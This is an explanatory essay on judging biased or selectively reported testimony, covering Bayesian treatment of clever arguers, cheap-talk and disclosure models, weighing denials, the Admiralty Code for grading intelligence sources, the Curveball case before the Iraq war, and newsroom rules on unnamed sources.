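In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, imagines a "clever arguer" paid to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can choose which ones to mention. Each fact he offers is evidence, yet a buyer who simply adds up the facts will end up believing whatever the arguer wants. Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to also consider that this speaker, with his particular motives, chose to mention those facts.

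Yudkowsky's simplest case is a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Somebody flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky observes that the chance of a heads bias could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to reveal those three flips however they landed, the chance is 89 percent. If the speaker always names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is only 59 percent, since a coin that favours tails will still produce three or more heads about 70 percent of the time. If the speaker names every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is about 6 percent.

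A podcast guest who sat through forty meetings may accurately recount three alarming remarks. To judge what those remarks show, the listener has to estimate how many such remarks forty meetings would have produced under a fairly relaxed government, which is very likely more than three.

In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky also suggested that a listener's belief should rise while the clever arguer is still producing points, then drop sharply when he stops, because the listener now knows that he has no more. An hour-long interview in which a motivated guest offers only one weak anecdote is therefore worse for the guest's case than a short interview with the same anecdote.

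Partisans' accounts still count as evidence. Yudkowsky warned that people can use filtering as an excuse to discard any evidence they dislike, and that someone who already knows their own side's best arguments has no grounds for assuming there are others they haven't seen. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case is usually harder to build for a false claim than for a true one, so a motivated speaker who builds one has provided some evidence. This lends only a little support to accounts of private meetings, because inventing a remark takes much less ingenuity than inventing an argument.

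### What a biased speaker can convey

Economists use models of "cheap talk" to study how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more, wants something, and can say anything without penalty. In the founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, a biased speaker conveys only which rough category the truth falls into. The closer the interests of speaker and listener, the finer the categories can be.

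In the standard example, an official knows the probability that the government will adopt some rule, while the listener considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The listener wants an accurate estimate, but the official wants the listener to believe a figure ten points above the truth. If the listener took the official's figures at face value, the official would add ten points to each. The listener would learn to subtract ten, the official would add more, and the listener could not believe any exact figure.

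The official can still credibly send two messages, "unlikely" when the true figure is below 30 and "likely" when it is above 30. A listener who hears "unlikely" settles on 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "likely" settles on 65. Because of his 10-point bias, an official who knows the figure is exactly 30 would like people to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he is indifferent. Below 30 he does better with "unlikely" and above it with "likely", so he has no reason to lie. He could convey seven ranges if his bias were one point, but nothing if it were 25 points or more.

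When an interested insider puts the odds of a new rule at 80 percent, the number deserves no more attention than the word "likely". Some speakers can't convey even that much. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and all of them say they are good. The official in the earlier example conveys something only because, when the odds are low enough, he would not want people to think they are high. A campaigner who always wants the public as frightened as possible, or a lobbyist who always wants it as calm as possible, is more like the job applicants.

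In a second family of models, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can check whatever they reveal. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the earlier work into these two families. A podcast remark is close to cheap talk, while a published email or recording is close to checkable disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, found that when buyers can check what a salesman discloses, they expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to his product. If every product has a grade from 1 to 10 that only the salesman knows but that he can prove, a salesman with a 10 will certainly show it. Buyers then know that a silent salesman has at most a 9, so one with a 9 gains by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until buyers take silence to mean a 1.

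Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has the information and could reveal it freely. Insiders often don't meet these conditions, because somebody who didn't attend the meeting has nothing to reveal, and somebody who did may have signed a secrecy agreement. As long as some people are silent for innocent reasons, those with something to hide can be silent too. In the dispute over Amodei's alleged missile remark, the lack of documents may mean only that nobody took notes. Silence is stronger evidence when a former official announces that she has an email proving her story and then doesn't publish it. Either something prevents her from releasing it or it is less helpful than she implied.

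### Admissions and denials

A statement against interest, meaning one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it, is persuasive because people rarely invent such statements. Suppose an official would admit a real blunder only 10 percent of the time, but would make one up 1 percent of the time. The ratio is 10, so an admission would raise a forecaster's belief that the blunder happened from 10 percent to 53 percent. Most officials who blundered would keep quiet, but that doesn't weaken the admission, because only the ratio matters.

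A speaker's interest can be hard to identify, as with Buchanan's admission about the chip controls. An AI executive who warns that the company's own models could be dangerous seems to be speaking against interest, but the warning may also impress investors or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It may also be sincere. A forecaster who can't tell which audience the speaker has in mind should treat the admission as an ordinary claim. Forecasters should be especially careful with small admissions, because a speaker can confess to something minor to seem candid about something major.

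The same arithmetic applies to denials. The table continues the invented story about the minister, starting with the forecaster at 25 percent after the lobbyist's account. It lists three ways the minister might respond, with made-up chances of each.

| Minister's response | Chance if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | 40% | 75% | 0.53 | 15% |
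| Partial denial | 30% | 5% | 6 | 67% |
| No comment | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 33% |

A flat denial should lower belief in a reported promise only slightly, because a minister who made the promise may well deny it too. A denial is stronger evidence when lying would be riskier, for example under oath or when the other side might have a recording. Its weight also depends on exactly what the speaker denied. When an Anthropic spokesperson called the missile story "patently false", readers couldn't tell whether that covered the whole conversation, the quoted words or only officials' interpretation of them.

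A partial denial disputes some detail and leaves the rest alone, as in "no final decision has been made" or "the minister gave no such assurance at that meeting". It is the most damaging response in the table because an innocent minister could have said something stronger. Mowshowitz advises readers to notice suspiciously specific denials and to assume that the writer could not have used a blunter sentence, though he allows that legal caution can also produce odd wording. If the ministry's lawyers narrow all its statements, so that it would partially deny even a false story 20 percent of the time, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. A partial denial can also be the honest response to a story that is half right, and the forecaster should then split the story and judge the halves separately.

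How much a refusal to comment should change a forecast depends on how the office usually responds. An office that never comments on private meetings would refuse whether the story was true or false, so its refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if an office firmly denied the last six false stories and declines to comment on a new one, its refusal is some evidence that the new story is true.

### How people weigh sources in experiments

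Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine the source and the content of a message as Bayes' rule requires. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for instance, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. Dave had read about either one experiment or fifty that found no side effects, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from a "wowee.com" address. Students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, and strong evidence helped more when it came from the reliable source. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read advertisements for an energy drink, and source and content again multiplied each other's effect.

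Madsen and colleagues divide reliability into expertise, the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness, the intention to give it. A carpenter with surplus timber to sell may know wood well and still recommend the wrong kind. Forecasters listen to insiders because they know far more than outside commentators, but insiders also tend to want people to believe their version of events. Expertise can make this worse, since someone who knows a ministry well can invent a plausible story about it.

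People can also distrust a source too much. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 91 people to rate claims on a scale from 0 to 10, then rate them again after imagining that a particular person had made them. Claims about cough remedies, for example, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average, and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72. Participants treated an unreliable speaker's endorsement as evidence against the claim rather than ignoring it.

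A claim should lower belief in what it asserts only when the speaker is more likely to make it if it is false than if it is true. That might describe a practised liar giving directions, but it hardly ever describes a partisan insider, who is usually happy to tell a convenient story when it is true and somewhat less likely to tell it when it isn't. The lobbyist's ratio of 3 could fall to 1 if he were just as willing to tell the story when it was false, but it would fall below 1 only if he preferred false stories to equally useful true ones. Collins and colleagues point to the danger in politics, where supporters of rival parties who treat each other's claims as evidence for the opposite will move further apart every time either side speaks.

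### Bounded distrust

A listener who neither accepts everything a partisan says nor assumes the opposite needs a way to sort the partisan's claims. In *Bounded Distrust*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that biased sources break some rules constantly and others almost never, and that a reader who learns the difference can learn a lot from them. For example, he says that if Fox News, the conservative television channel, reported a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage, a liberal who distrusts the channel should believe it, because Fox slants its coverage but doesn't invent shootings.

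In Bayesian terms, Alexander is saying that one speaker can have a different likelihood ratio for each kind of claim. Another of his examples shows that a source can mislead without stating anything false. A Washington Post article gave readers the impression that Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were friends, partly by reporting that Lincoln read a newspaper that published Marx's work and that an American ambassador had sent Marx's group a letter, which was really a form letter. Alexander also imagines a Soviet government that announces a "good" harvest in famine years and a "glorious" one when there is food, so that citizens who know the code learn the truth even though the announcements are false.

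In *On Bounded Distrust*, Mowshowitz accepts the core of Alexander's argument but thinks it describes an earlier decade. By 2022, he argues, journalists and officials faced much weaker consequences for breaking the old rules, and most people didn't know what the new rules were. He also describes the "One Time", when a trusted source decides the stakes justify sacrificing its reputation for a single large lie. A long record of honesty in small matters doesn't protect against that. Accounts of private meetings about a law worth billions to a company seem a likely place for such a lie.

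His reasons for believing the Yankee Stadium report are more useful. It makes specific claims about physical events, anyone could quickly show that it was false, and being caught would hurt the network. The story also goes against the network's interest, there is live footage, and the network doesn't usually invent such things. If there were no footage and the network favoured gun control, his confidence would fall only from near certainty to about 95 percent.

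Another critic, Zack M. Davis, objects in *Conflict Theory of Bounded Distrust* that Alexander treats lies as something skilled readers learn to predict, and so avoids asking what the lies are for. Davis compares official euphemism to a driver asking a police officer whether they could "take care of the ticket here", which invites a corrupt officer to take a bribe without giving an honest one enough to make an arrest. Davis argues that official half-truths similarly inform a government's friends while denying its critics a plain statement to rally against. One reader replied that the honest officer understands the hint too, so understanding a code doesn't make anyone an accomplice. That seems right, and a forecaster who only wants to know what will happen can use Alexander's method without settling the argument. But Davis does have a point about people who vouch for a source. When a host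 assures listeners that a guest would never lie about such a thing, the host may be a good judge of the guest or may be on the guest's side.

Bounded distrust fits insider accounts less well than it fits news channels. Almost nothing on Mowshowitz's list applies to a remark made in a closed room, because there is no footage, nobody can quickly expose a false report, and the few witnesses may have reasons to keep quiet. A listener also can't learn a speaker's code, as Soviet citizens could, if the speaker has described perhaps two meetings in public. The approach works better for claims about the circumstances of the remark, such as whether a meeting took place or a draft order exists. A guest who makes a false claim about these risks contradiction from calendars, visitor logs and the draft's other readers, so such claims deserve more trust than anything about what the minister meant.

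How much the risk of correction restrains a speaker depends on what the speaker expects to come out. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy misreported Dean Rusk's attendance at the ExComm meetings, even though many people could have corrected him. The tapes of the meetings were secret when Kennedy wrote, and he may have assumed that they would stay that way.

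## How do intelligence services grade sources, and does grading work?

Intelligence services often depend on informants who want money, asylum or the overthrow of a government, and the analyst who reads a report has usually never met the person behind it. British naval intelligence dealt with this during the Second World War by attaching a short grade, such as B2, to each report. NATO adopted the system, which is still known as the Admiralty Code. The letter grades the source and the number grades the information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions NATO used in 2003, which come to this in shortened form:

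| Grade | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in this case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, and grounds for some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than not in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Past use has shown the source to be unworthy of any confidence |
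| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
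| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

F means the grader cannot judge the source's reliability, and 6 means the grader cannot judge whether the information is true. An F is not a worse grade than an E, because it means the source has no record rather than a bad one. Graders may use 6 only when no other number fits.

The grader must judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) separately. A usually reliable source whose report is probably true gets B2, and the same source gets B6 for a report that nobody can check against other information. The rule makes sense because reliable sources sometimes pass on false reports and liars sometimes tell the truth.

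A grade of 1 is harder to earn than its label suggests, because the grader has to be certain that the new report comes from a different source than the information it confirms. If two reports agree but might share an origin, the highest possible grade is 2.

Grades 3, 4 and 5 depend on how well a report fits what the service already believes. A true report that a government is about to reverse its policy would therefore get a 4 or a 5, and a lie from someone who knows what the service expects to hear could easily get a 3. This is a problem for forecasters, who learn the most from reports that don't fit those beliefs.

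### Grading an investor on a podcast

Suppose an investor says on a podcast in October that a White House official told him in May that the government would limit the size of new data centres by the end of the year. He owns shares in several AI companies, and he has never described a government meeting in public before.

His grade is F rather than B because he became successful and well known by picking companies, which doesn't show how accurately he reports conversations.

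The number depends on what else the grader knows. If officials have complained for months that data centres use too much electricity, the account fits and gets a 3. If they have instead been speeding up construction permits, it gets a 4. Suppose a second investor tells the same story. If both investors heard it from the same official, the second account helps confirm what the official said but not what the government intends. A grader might reasonably give a 1 to the claim about the official's words and leave the claim about policy at 3.

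The code doesn't record motive, so "F3" leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know about this investor. A retired civil servant with no shares, telling the same story on her first podcast, would also get F3. Yet in the earlier example, the lobbyist had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the clerk had 30, entirely because the lobbyist had a much stronger reason to tell the story if it was false.

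The grade also doesn't show what access the investor had. He may have sat across a table from the official, or he may have heard about the conversation from a business partner. If he later gives a dozen accurate accounts of fundraising rounds, a grader could raise him to a B, and that B would then apply to whatever he says about the White House. He also gets one grade for the whole story, although the evidence on memory suggests trusting him much more about the subject of the meeting than about a detail like "by the end of the year". A careful grader can at least fix this last problem by grading each part of the story separately.

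### Describing a source in words

American intelligence agencies now have to describe their sources in words as well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress required common standards for analysis. The Director of National Intelligence set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) lists the directive's nine elements of good analytic practice, the first of which is to describe properly the quality and credibility of the underlying sources. The directive tells analysts to consider, among other things, a source's access, motivation and possible bias. A companion, Directive 206, covers how finished reports should cite and describe sources, and encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sourcing as a whole.

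For the investor, an analyst might write: "The speaker says an unnamed official told him this directly. He spoke five months later and mentioned no notes. He holds shares in companies that already own large data centres and would gain from a limit on new ones. This is his first public account of a government meeting."

That takes longer to read than F3, but a reader can use it to estimate how often a man like him would tell this story if it were false. A critic can also correct it. If his companies turn out to be planning new data centres, a limit would hurt them, and he may be raising the alarm to stop it. He would still be an interested party, but he would have reason to exaggerate something different, perhaps how firm the plan was.

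Written standards are hard to apply consistently. Marcoci and colleagues asked 15 people to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a detailed form that the Director's office uses to check compliance with Directive 203. The raters were graduates or doctoral students in the humanities who had experience marking essays and had practised together for two hours. Even so, one rater's scores were a poor guide to another's. Averages over several raters were much more consistent, and the researchers recommend using at least three. The form covers the whole report, including its logic and treatment of uncertainty, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well people describe sources. It is still a reason for a forecaster to have two colleagues assess an important account before either hears anyone else's opinion.

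### What graders do with the code

The first tests of the code took place in the US Army. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports in the exercise had any grade. Of the graded reports, 87 percent had a matching pair (A with 1, B with 2 and so on down to F with 6), and 74 percent were B2, one of 36 possible combinations.

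B2 is probably popular partly because it lets a grader signal that a report is valuable without sounding overconfident or too uncritical, as Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggest in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*. They argue that grading methods hide the subjectivity of these judgments instead of guiding it, and they would replace all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

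Graders can have a good reason to give matching pairs. As Samet points out, when a grader knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. But the number then only repeats the letter, and a reader who sees "B2" may think somebody checked the report separately from the source.

Graders also make mistakes when they do consider the number carefully. Baker and Mace later compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the course's own answers. Their grades differed from those answers on about 15 percent of the letters and 49 percent of the numbers. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, didn't help.

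Samet's own experiment was about readers of grades. His subjects were 37 Army captains who had nearly finished a career course in military intelligence, and who averaged 64 percent on a quiz about the wording of the scales. He asked them to suppose that a report said their camp would be attacked tomorrow, and to give the probability of an attack for each grade the report might carry. He left out F and 6 because those grades express no judgment. The average answers were:

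| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| **2** | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| **3** | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| **4** | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| **5** | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

Moving a report one step down the number scale lowered the captains' estimate of its chance of being true by about 15 points, while one step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source a 75 percent chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source 38 percent. Giving more weight to the number seems right, and it suggests that a forecaster with an hour to check a podcast claim should look for confirmation rather than research the guest's career.

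The captains' individual answers varied widely around these averages. One captain put the label "possibly true" by itself at 40 percent, and another put it at 80. For a typical pair of letter and number, the highest and lowest answers were about 45 points apart. The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings. Readers can therefore use grades to tell which of two reports the grader trusts more, but grades are a very poor guide to how much the grader trusts either one.

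The average for "possibly true" was 61 percent, which is far too high for many policy claims. A report gets a 3 if it doesn't conflict with what the service already knows. Many possible government actions are consistent with past behaviour, but a government takes few of them in any given year. If limits on data centres had a base rate of 5 percent a year, a forecaster who read the investor's F3 as "about 60 percent" would have raised the probability twelvefold because of a claim from a man with no track record.

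The rule about judging the letter and number separately also fared badly. Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two as unrelated when Samet asked them to guess a missing letter or number from the other. At the end, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently. Samet recommended replacing the pair with one number for the likelihood that the report is true, and keeping each source's record separately. He said a service might also keep different records for different subjects, so the investor's B for fundraising would not apply to a story about the White House.

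### Does a mismatched grade confuse people?

A report graded A5 comes from an excellent source but is probably false, which sounds hard to interpret. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked intelligence analysts to judge the same grades twice. The analysts' answers seemed more consistent for matching grades, such as A1 and E5, than for clashing ones, such as A5 and E1.

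That finding has not held up well. The researchers had scored steadiness in a way that tends to show small errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. A larger follow-up tested 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) with a scoring rule that does not favour extreme answers. Their answers were steadiest for partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, and least steady for matching ones. Applying the new rule to the 2023 data also removed the original result.

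The new rule also has a slight bias, against extreme answers. When the researchers compared only grades that people rate at about the same level, one of two comparisons still favoured matching grades, though the sample was small. It is therefore unclear whether mismatched grades confuse analysts. Conclusions in this field can depend heavily on the choice of formula.

In the follow-up, analysts also rated reports that consisted only of a grade. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate each report's accuracy, informativeness and trustworthiness, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating. Their effects were similar except on trustworthiness, where the letter counted for more. Samet's captains, by contrast, had relied mainly on the number. A good number also helped a report more when the source was reliable.

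That exception is relevant to podcasts. People were asked how trustworthy the information was, but they answered partly as if the question had been about the source. A listener who asks "do I trust this?" after an interview will probably judge the guest, and would do better to ask "how likely is this to be true?" In the follow-up, perceived accuracy was also the only rating that consistently predicted whether people would use a report.

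When the researchers repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, 13 percent of whom had seen the scales before, the results were much the same. This may mean that training has little effect on how people read these grades, but about four in ten of the analysts had not said they were familiar with the scales either, so both groups may have been mostly beginners.

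### Unreliable sources with striking stories

Even with a perfect grade, the reader would still have to do some arithmetic, and people tend to make a particular kind of mistake in it. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of known reliability and asked them which of two hypotheses each report favoured, and by what odds.

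Take a fact that would occur 90 percent of the time under the first hypothesis and 10 percent of the time under the second. Anyone who saw it directly should favour the first hypothesis by 9 to 1. Now suppose that the reader learns of it from a source who reports correctly 60 percent of the time and says the opposite the other 40. The source would report the fact under the first hypothesis either by being right when it occurred or by being wrong when it didn't, and similarly under the second:

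$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0.9}=\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx 1.4$$

When a fact would be worth 9 to 1 if true, and its source is 60 percent reliable, the report is worth only 1.4 to 1. Johnson's analysis indicated that the soldiers instead judged what the fact would be worth if true, then scaled that down by the source's reliability, which here would give 5.4 to 1. They generally gave reports too little weight, but this error shrank as sources became less reliable, and they generally gave too much weight to reports from the least reliable sources.

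The error from scaling down grows as the source gets worse and the story gets more striking. In this example, a source who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so his reports should change nothing, yet scaling down would still give odds of 4.5 to 1. This is how a careful person ends up half believing a wild story from someone they know to be unreliable, when they should have discounted it almost entirely.

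Structured methods have not fixed this kind of problem. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a CIA technique in which analysts list hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then mark how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The 227 participants, all Canadians with university degrees, first stated what probability each verbal phrase and Admiralty grade meant to them, then judged six cases involving a suspect and two graded informants. This let the researchers compare participants' conclusions with what their own reading of the evidence implied. Participants changed their minds too little whether or not they used the technique, and the technique did not make their judgments more consistent.

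### The missing test

None of these experiments shows whether the grades are right. A service could find out by counting how many of the reports it graded B2 over some years proved true, then doing the same for C3 and the other grades. If 80 percent of the B2 reports and 60 percent of the C3 reports were true, a reader would know how far to trust reports with those grades. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

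Samet said in 1975 that any numerical scale would have to match outcomes, so that, for example, 70 percent of the reports given a 70 percent likelihood turned out to be true. He expected formidable problems in getting people to achieve this. Some reports are never confirmed or refuted, and a service may declare a report true because later reports agree with it, even though those came from the same person. If three quarters of all reports are graded B2, the share that prove true would show how reliable the service's reporting is on average, but the grades would do little to separate good reports from bad.

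The written standards have the same gap. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds that agencies judge their analysis in three ways, all imperfect: whether it met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. An agency that checks only whether its analysts described their sources properly could give a false report its highest rating.

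### Curveball and the report that nobody withdrew

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Their main source was an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on the programme as a chemical engineer. Karvetski and Mandel note that he fabricated his claims, which formed a significant part of the evidence behind the invasion.

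German intelligence questioned Curveball and shared what he said with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost a hundred reports from him. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the intelligence failure, reported in 2005 that nearly all the information about mobile laboratories had come from him. The Germans had refused to give the Americans direct access to him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to find out whether he was telling the truth.

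A source earns a B only if somebody has checked his earlier reports and found them true. Nobody had done this for the central part of Curveball's story, so his hundred reports could look like a track record without being one for that part. He was like the lobbyist who repeats his story on a second podcast, except that each repetition arrived as a separate official document.

Curveball also appeared to have support. When Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, he described Curveball's account and said three other sources backed it up. One was a former Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress had introduced to the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Congress was an exile group, led by Ahmed Chalabi, that wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein.

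By then the agency had already issued a fabrication notice, in May 2002, formally warning that the major had made up his information. But according to the WMD Commission, it did not recall his original report, and analysts began using that report again within a few months. The report went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, and then into Powell's speech.

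The grading worked in this instance, since somebody correctly identified an E source and said so in writing. The failure came afterwards, because the warning and the report were separate documents and an analyst could easily find one without the other. The volume of material may have made this worse. In experiments on how analysts use new information about a source's reliability, they seemed less likely to change their judgments much when they had a lot to read. A forecaster has the same problem on a smaller scale when an outlet issues a correction in March to a story that moved a forecast in January. The correction helps only if the forecaster has recorded which estimates relied on the story.

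Investigators disagreed about how much harm the exiles did. The WMD Commission found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had coached Curveball, and said that sources connected with the group had little effect on the assessments overall. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2006 that false information from such sources supported key assessments and circulated widely, though several of its Republican members rejected this. The dispute seems to be partly about how to measure the exiles' influence, since they supplied only a small share of the reports, but one of those reports appeared to confirm the most frightening claim in the assessment.

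If the commission was right that nobody coached Curveball, he and the major told similar false stories without arranging it. Both had reason to tell Western officials what would interest them, and those officials were plainly interested in hidden weapons. Two sources are independent only if their errors are unrelated, and people who want the same thing from the same audience can easily make the same error. A grader who gave the major's report a 1 because the major had never met Curveball would have followed the wording of the code and still been badly misled.

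Analysts may count overlapping evidence twice even when the overlap is obvious. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as separate, and did so more when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious.

### How the newspapers joined in

The Iraqi National Congress was supplying journalists at the same time. In June 2002 it sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a list of 108 English-language news articles that had used its information, Knight Ridder reported in 2004. The list was part of its case for American funding, so it may have claimed too much credit, but it shows that the group regarded news coverage as one of its products.

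In December 2001 the New York Times ran a front-page story about an Iraqi defector who said he had worked on secret weapons sites, including one under a Baghdad hospital. In May 2004 the paper's editors listed it among the stories on Iraq that the paper had failed to check or follow up properly. American officials had since taken the man back to Iraq to point out the sites and found no evidence of weapons programmes there. The editors wrote that many of the faulty articles had relied at least partly on Iraqi exiles and defectors who wanted regime change, and that American officials who favoured intervention had often been eager to confirm the exiles' claims.

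Those confirmations were the most dangerous part. A reporter who checked a defector's story with an official was doing what editors ask, but the official might believe the story because the same exile group had taken the same kind of defector to an intelligence agency. The reporter then seemed to have two independent sources, and a reader who also heard the claim in a speech seemed to have three, though they could all trace back to that group.

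If each source were as good as the lobbyist in the earlier example, three independent ones would raise a reader's estimate from 10 percent to 75 percent. If all three got their information from the same exile, the estimate should rise only to 25 percent, as it would with the lobbyist alone.

Officials could also create circular reporting themselves. On 8 September 2002 the New York Times cited administration officials in reporting that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The same morning Vice President Dick Cheney discussed the tubes on television and referred viewers to the story. The article said that its information came from officials, but a viewer who heard Cheney mention it would reasonably have taken it as independent support for the government's claim. The tubes were almost certainly for conventional rockets, as experts at the US Department of Energy had argued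 before the war.

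## What do newsrooms check that podcasts and memoirs do not?

Large news organisations publish rules for handling unnamed sources, which a forecaster can use to estimate how much checking a story received. Podcast hosts rarely have such rules. Memoirs get some review, but mostly by people looking for secrets or grounds for a lawsuit.

### The written rules

*Telling the Story*, from the news agency Associated Press, allows reporters to use an unnamed source only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the story needs it and they can't get it on other terms. The source must be reliable and in a position to know directly. A manager must learn the source's name and approve the material. The agency also routinely requires more than one source. In rare cases it accepts a single authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy. That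 exception is a little generous, since John Dean's detailed memories were sometimes wrong.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only with special authorisation. Reporters have to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. This assessment resembles the Admiralty Code's letter grade, but it includes motive, which the grade leaves out, and readers never see it. Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, staff should be reluctant to rely on one source, and should prefer a named one if they must.

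The New York Times tightened its rules on unnamed sources in March 2016. The previous July, it had relied on such sources to report that the Justice Department was opening a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, a claim it later withdrew. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, published the new rules. One of the paper's three most senior editors had to approve any story whose main point came entirely from unnamed sources, in a conversation about nothing else. A department head or deputy had to approve every other use of unnamed sources. The editors accepted that the paper would lose some scoops. Poynter (2016) reported in a follow-up that, four months later, the paper estimated it was using unnamed sources about 30 percent less, though the paper's standards editor said precise numbers were hard to pin down.

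Online News Association's *Confidential sources* notes that many organisations say they rarely use confidential sources but in fact use them often. Newsrooms also publish honest mistakes. In an interview in Public Radio East's *Why the media uses anonymous sources* (2016), Dana Priest of the Washington Post recalled getting a story wrong because she had misunderstood a source who hadn't meant to mislead her. She said the main check was that other agencies would call to say a story was untrue, and the paper then had to correct it. That check is weaker when a story concerns a meeting that nobody else knew about.

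The Associated Press requires reporters to describe a source's motive when it is relevant, and the Times asks for the same as far as possible. An older Times memo, in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, suggested that reporters answer questions about a source, such as whether she favoured the bill or whether the company had fired him. But answering them fully may expose the source. When only a handful of people have seen a draft, as with most of the AI Action Plan, "an official who opposed the chapter on exports" would effectively identify the person.

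### The right of reply

The Associated Press requires reporters to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story shows in a bad light, and to give them reasonable time to answer. Reuters says the subjects of allegations must have a chance to give their side, and the BBC's guidelines presume a right of reply for anyone its programmes accuse of wrongdoing. *Section seven* (2021), from the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom, says that people a programme accuses of wrongdoing or incompetence should normally get a timely opportunity to respond.

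This rule helps forecasters because it produces a denial, an admission or a refusal to comment that they can weigh against the original story. The Washington Post's story about Amodei and the missile included Anthropic's denial. Someone who heard the official tell that story on a podcast would have had to wait for Anthropic to notice and respond.

The Associated Press forbids its reporters to write that someone declined to comment if they are already quoting that person anonymously. At an outlet without this rule, an official who "declined to comment" may also be the article's "person familiar with the matter."

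### "People familiar with the matter"

In an outlet that follows these rules, the phrase means that real people talked to a reporter, an editor knows the identity of at least one of them, and the newsroom thought they were in a position to know. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether those people attended the meeting, read a summary or heard about it from someone else.

The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends replacing "an anonymous source" with something like "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing". Readers then know that minutes and a filing exist, which someone else can later confirm.

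A report that cites several sources may also rest on one person's account. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. But if a deputy chief of staff tells six aides that the president has decided to sign an order on AI, and two of them separately call the same reporter, the reporter may honestly write "two people familiar with the matter". Like the two investors who heard the same official, the aides can confirm only what the deputy said.

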